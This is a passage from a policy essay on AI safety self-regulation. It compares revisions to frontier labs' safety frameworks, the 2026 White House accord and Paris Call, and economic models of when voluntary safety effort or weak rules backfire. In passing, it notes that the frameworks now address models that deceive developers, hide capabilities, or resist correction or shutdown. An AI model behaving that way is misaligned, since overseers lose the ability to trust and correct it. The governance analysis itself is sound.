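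A delay is irreversible in the sense that Anthropic can't recover its six weeks, but it doesn't commit the company to delaying its next model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was discussing earlier changes of pace when he told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### How the safety frameworks changed

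Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. All three companies revised these documents in 2025, and Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026.

| Revision | What the company added | What it dropped or made conditional |
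|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels, and an approach to models that deceive their developers | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research on newer risks, such as models that hide what they can do | Persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
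| Anthropic, May 2025 | First use of its stricter safeguards, for Claude Opus 4 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, at that level of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, and models that resist correction or shutdown | No major commitment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk | The pledge to stop training, whatever rivals did, unless it had adequate safeguards in advance |

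Companies also missed some commitments that cost little to meet. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, although it had promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit to be open about its testing. Writing the documentation costs little, but waiting for it can delay a launch.

Companies should weaken revocable promises when the threat of regulation weakens, and the timing partly fits. Most of the retreats came while the Trump administration opposed new AI rules and Republicans were trying to stop the states from making their own. Anthropic took its costlier steps in the autumn of 2026, when Congress was considering strict bills. But Google DeepMind expanded its framework during the period when most of the retreats happened, and the incidents of summer 2026 alarmed the companies as well as the legislators, so the threat of a law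 may have had little to do with these changes.

The wording of the frameworks points to another cause. By early 2026 all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. In the preemption models a firm abandons its effort when campaigners go away. Here a careless competitor can release a company from its promise while the campaigners are still at the door, and then that company's retreat may release the next one. (OpenAI's framework limits this. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.)

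### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, one of two joint commitments that autumn. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is only "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

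The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to outside testing is much weaker. According to the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already does some outside testing has agreed to nothing new.

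The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That could become a serious duty, but it requires nothing in countries without such standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and xAI is on neither list.

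Yet Google, Meta and xAI did sign the White House accord, as did OpenAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Cost is unlikely to explain the difference, since both texts ask for little that these companies would find expensive. Who was asking may explain it better. President Trump can veto a federal law, and his administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, so companies had good reason to please him. President Macron has much less control over the rules American companies face.

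In return for the companies' safety efforts, the White House can offer to veto new regulation passed by Congress, which is very valuable to them. But it can't promise that the states will refrain from regulating or that the next president will honor the agreement.

### Sincere concern or an advantage over rivals

Anthropic has asked for stricter laws than any other frontier company, and its motives are disputed. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry runs regulation for its own benefit. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Amodei replied at the time that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, put its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million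 in annual revenue.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. A rule that slows every company down could preserve their current ranking. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks he should have less power. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubts that the company wants to slow down.

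The two readings predict different kinds of law. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs should want rules slightly stricter than its own practice, one national standard, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complies.

Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that compliance with a new law shouldn't shield AI companies from liability, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. The waiting period he proposes is four to six times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. However, Anthropic's draft bill set a very high threshold for blocking a model.

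Asking for regulation also costs a company little. If a strict law would cost Anthropic $1 billion and Amodei's support raises its chance of passing by one percentage point, that support costs the company an expected $10 million, which it could easily recover through a better reputation with staff and customers. So the essay is weaker evidence of sincerity than the training delay, if the delay is real, or the millions Anthropic has given to groups that favour regulation.

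Another complaint is that the industry is asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the criticisms of the July letter from AI company staff, which Amodei also signed. The complaint partly overlooks the difference between one company delaying alone and companies delaying together. A reader replying to StanislavKrym argued that if things go well 80 percent of the time when Anthropic develops advanced AI first and 60 percent when a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. But this argument depends on each company believing that it is more careful than the rest, which any of them can believe.

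The other companies are harder to classify. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, while OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to the super PAC that campaigns for light regulation. Meta has refused both the European code of practice and the Paris Call. A bill that imposed a waiting period only on the most capable model on the market would be a good test of Anthropic's motives.

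### A model in which a weak safety rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI directly instead of adapting a model of pollution. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the AI model and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

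In the simplest version, with numbers chosen for illustration, each unit of final safety brings in 40, split equally. Let u be the safety that the general developer provides and s the final level:

General developer's profit = 20s − u²

Specialist's profit = 20s − (s − u)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next unit would cost it more than 20. Each stops at 10 units, so the product has 20 in total. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 16 units. If the general developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 16. The general developer then earns 320 instead of 300, so it stops investing in safety. The product's safety falls from 20 units to 16 because the required minimum is below what the companies provided without regulation.

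| Minimum for the specialist | Minimum for the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| 14 | None | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| 16 | None | 16 | 320 | 64 |
| 19 | None | 19 | 380 | 19 |
| 24 | 12 | 24 | 336 | 336 |

Any minimum between 15 and 20 backfires here. With a minimum below 15, the general developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop. The last row shows the paper's other main result, that rules on both companies can leave both better off. Each company gets only half the revenue that its safety work brings in, so each does too little. The law commits both to doing more, which they could not do through promises to each other.

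(The example fixes the split of revenue. In the paper the companies bargain over it once they know the rule, and weak rules on specialists can still backfire. Laufer and colleagues find that this happens in a wide range of settings, provided that the general developer would have invested something in safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit.)

The model leaves out lobbying and doesn't let anyone act before the rule arrives, so it can't show whether companies would restrain themselves under threat. It does suggest that general developers might lobby for weak rules on the uses of AI, since they gain from such rules and can pass nearly all the safety work to their customers. This is a reason to be wary when a frontier company argues that governments should regulate applications but not AI models, though there are also honest arguments for that position.

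Voluntary commitments do appear in a model by Han and colleagues (2022), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers race for supremacy in some area of AI, and skipping safety precautions makes them faster. Punishing everyone who skips precautions can do harm, because in some races the benefits of speed outweigh the risks. In the model, society does better when developers can choose whether to sign a safety pledge and only those who sign and then break it are punished. The Paris Call and the White House accord include pledges but no punishment for breaking them. The model leaves out advocacy groups and lobbying, so it doesn't replace the older models.

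### Which predictions change within the plausible range

The next table combines the previous section's estimates for Congress with this section's costs. Each column to the right of the range shows the prediction of one of the four views.

| Quantity | Plausible range | A stronger threat brings more effort | A strong threat can end effort | Firms lobby when blocking is cheap | Self-regulation and lobbying work together |
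|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage probability ρ | 5–50% for a moderate bill | Effort rises throughout | None if campaigns are cheap | Effort only once pivotal legislators would accept a law | Both grow towards even odds |
| Strictness M | Disclosure to blocking models | Depends on who bargains better | Effort for mild laws, none for strict ones | More lobbying against strict laws | More of both |
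| Organising cost k, as a share of the law's value to campaigners | Under 1% for strict laws, perhaps 20% for mild ones | Effort rises as k falls, up to a point | Effort at 20%, almost none at 1% | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Blocking cost B | Low now, high if the president backs a law | Costlier lobbying makes a deal easier | Not in the model | Lobbying when low, restraint when high | Early effort makes blocking cheaper |
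| Cost of effort | From nothing to five times as much alone as together | Deals for cheap effort, few for delay | Wider range with no effort | Lobbying against costly duties | Cheap effort plus lobbying |
| Visibility and commitment | Good for documents, poor for delay | No deal without trust | No preemption beyond slight doubt | Legislators may not credit hidden effort | Hidden effort doesn't soften opponents |

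The organising cost, k, changes the prediction most. For a disclosure law where k is 20 percent of the law's value to campaigners, Lyon and Maxwell's condition implies that companies would volunteer a third of what the law requires if ρ were 30 percent and 60 percent if ρ were 50 percent. For a strict law where k is only 1 percent of that value, they would volunteer nothing at either value of ρ, so the same rise in ρ would not increase their effort.

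The blocking cost matters little unless the law is very likely to pass. In the earlier example, where the law had a 90 percent chance of passing, making lobbying expensive restored nearly the full voluntary effort. With the same k but a 50 percent chance, the industry would volunteer nothing even if it had no lobbyists. So if Trump came to support a strict bill and its chances rose from 5 to 50 percent, the models give little reason to expect more restraint from that alone, because passage would have to be close to certain.

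ρ never reverses the view that stronger threats bring more effort, but the view can fail if the company and the regulator have no room for a deal. At even odds, a company in Segerson and Miceli's model would accept up to 71 percent of the mandate, and the regulator would settle for as little as 29 percent. If effort costs five times as much for a company that acts alone, the most it will accept falls to 32 percent, which leaves hardly any room for a deal. This assumes that rivals gain what the company loses, so the regulator's minimum doesn't change. Negotiating with all the frontier companies at once would restore most of that room, if antitrust law allowed it.

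Companies' behavior most resembles the last column, with plenty of cheap safety effort alongside heavy political spending. But it would look much the same if the cheap effort paid for itself. None of the four views predicts that a company would delay its own training while asking for a law to make the delay longer. A company would do that only if it were sincerely concerned about the risks or wanted its rivals held back.

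### What the pollution models leave out

Some of the harms that people fear from AI, such as losing control of a very capable system, would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Campaigners who believe this should care more about winning early and be less willing to wait and see whether a company keeps its promise. They have less reason to hurry over factory pollution, because a factory that pollutes too much this year can cut back next year, and campaigners who lose a vote can try again.

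The models also assume that the first units of effort do the most good, which is why a moderate agreement beats a gamble on a strict law. Lifland disagrees in the case of AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same point in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

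If that is right, a modest effort is worth almost nothing to campaigners, however much it costs the company. Suppose only the full mandate makes people safer, and it has a 36 percent chance of becoming law. An agreement for six tenths of the mandate is then worth zero, while pushing for the law is worth, on average, 36 percent of the mandate's full value, so no partial offer would persuade campaigners to stop. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which would make a useful amount of effort feasible. But Gould and Bostock calculate that the proposed waiting period would be well under a year, which is too short even on his view.

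Finally, the pollution models mostly add up or average the effort of all the firms, so a very clean company can make up for a dirty one. An AI catastrophe may instead depend on the least careful developer. The Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's agents, and safety spending by Anthropic or Google could not have prevented it. Even if one frontier company restrains itself a great deal, campaigners may still have reason to want a law that restrains the others.
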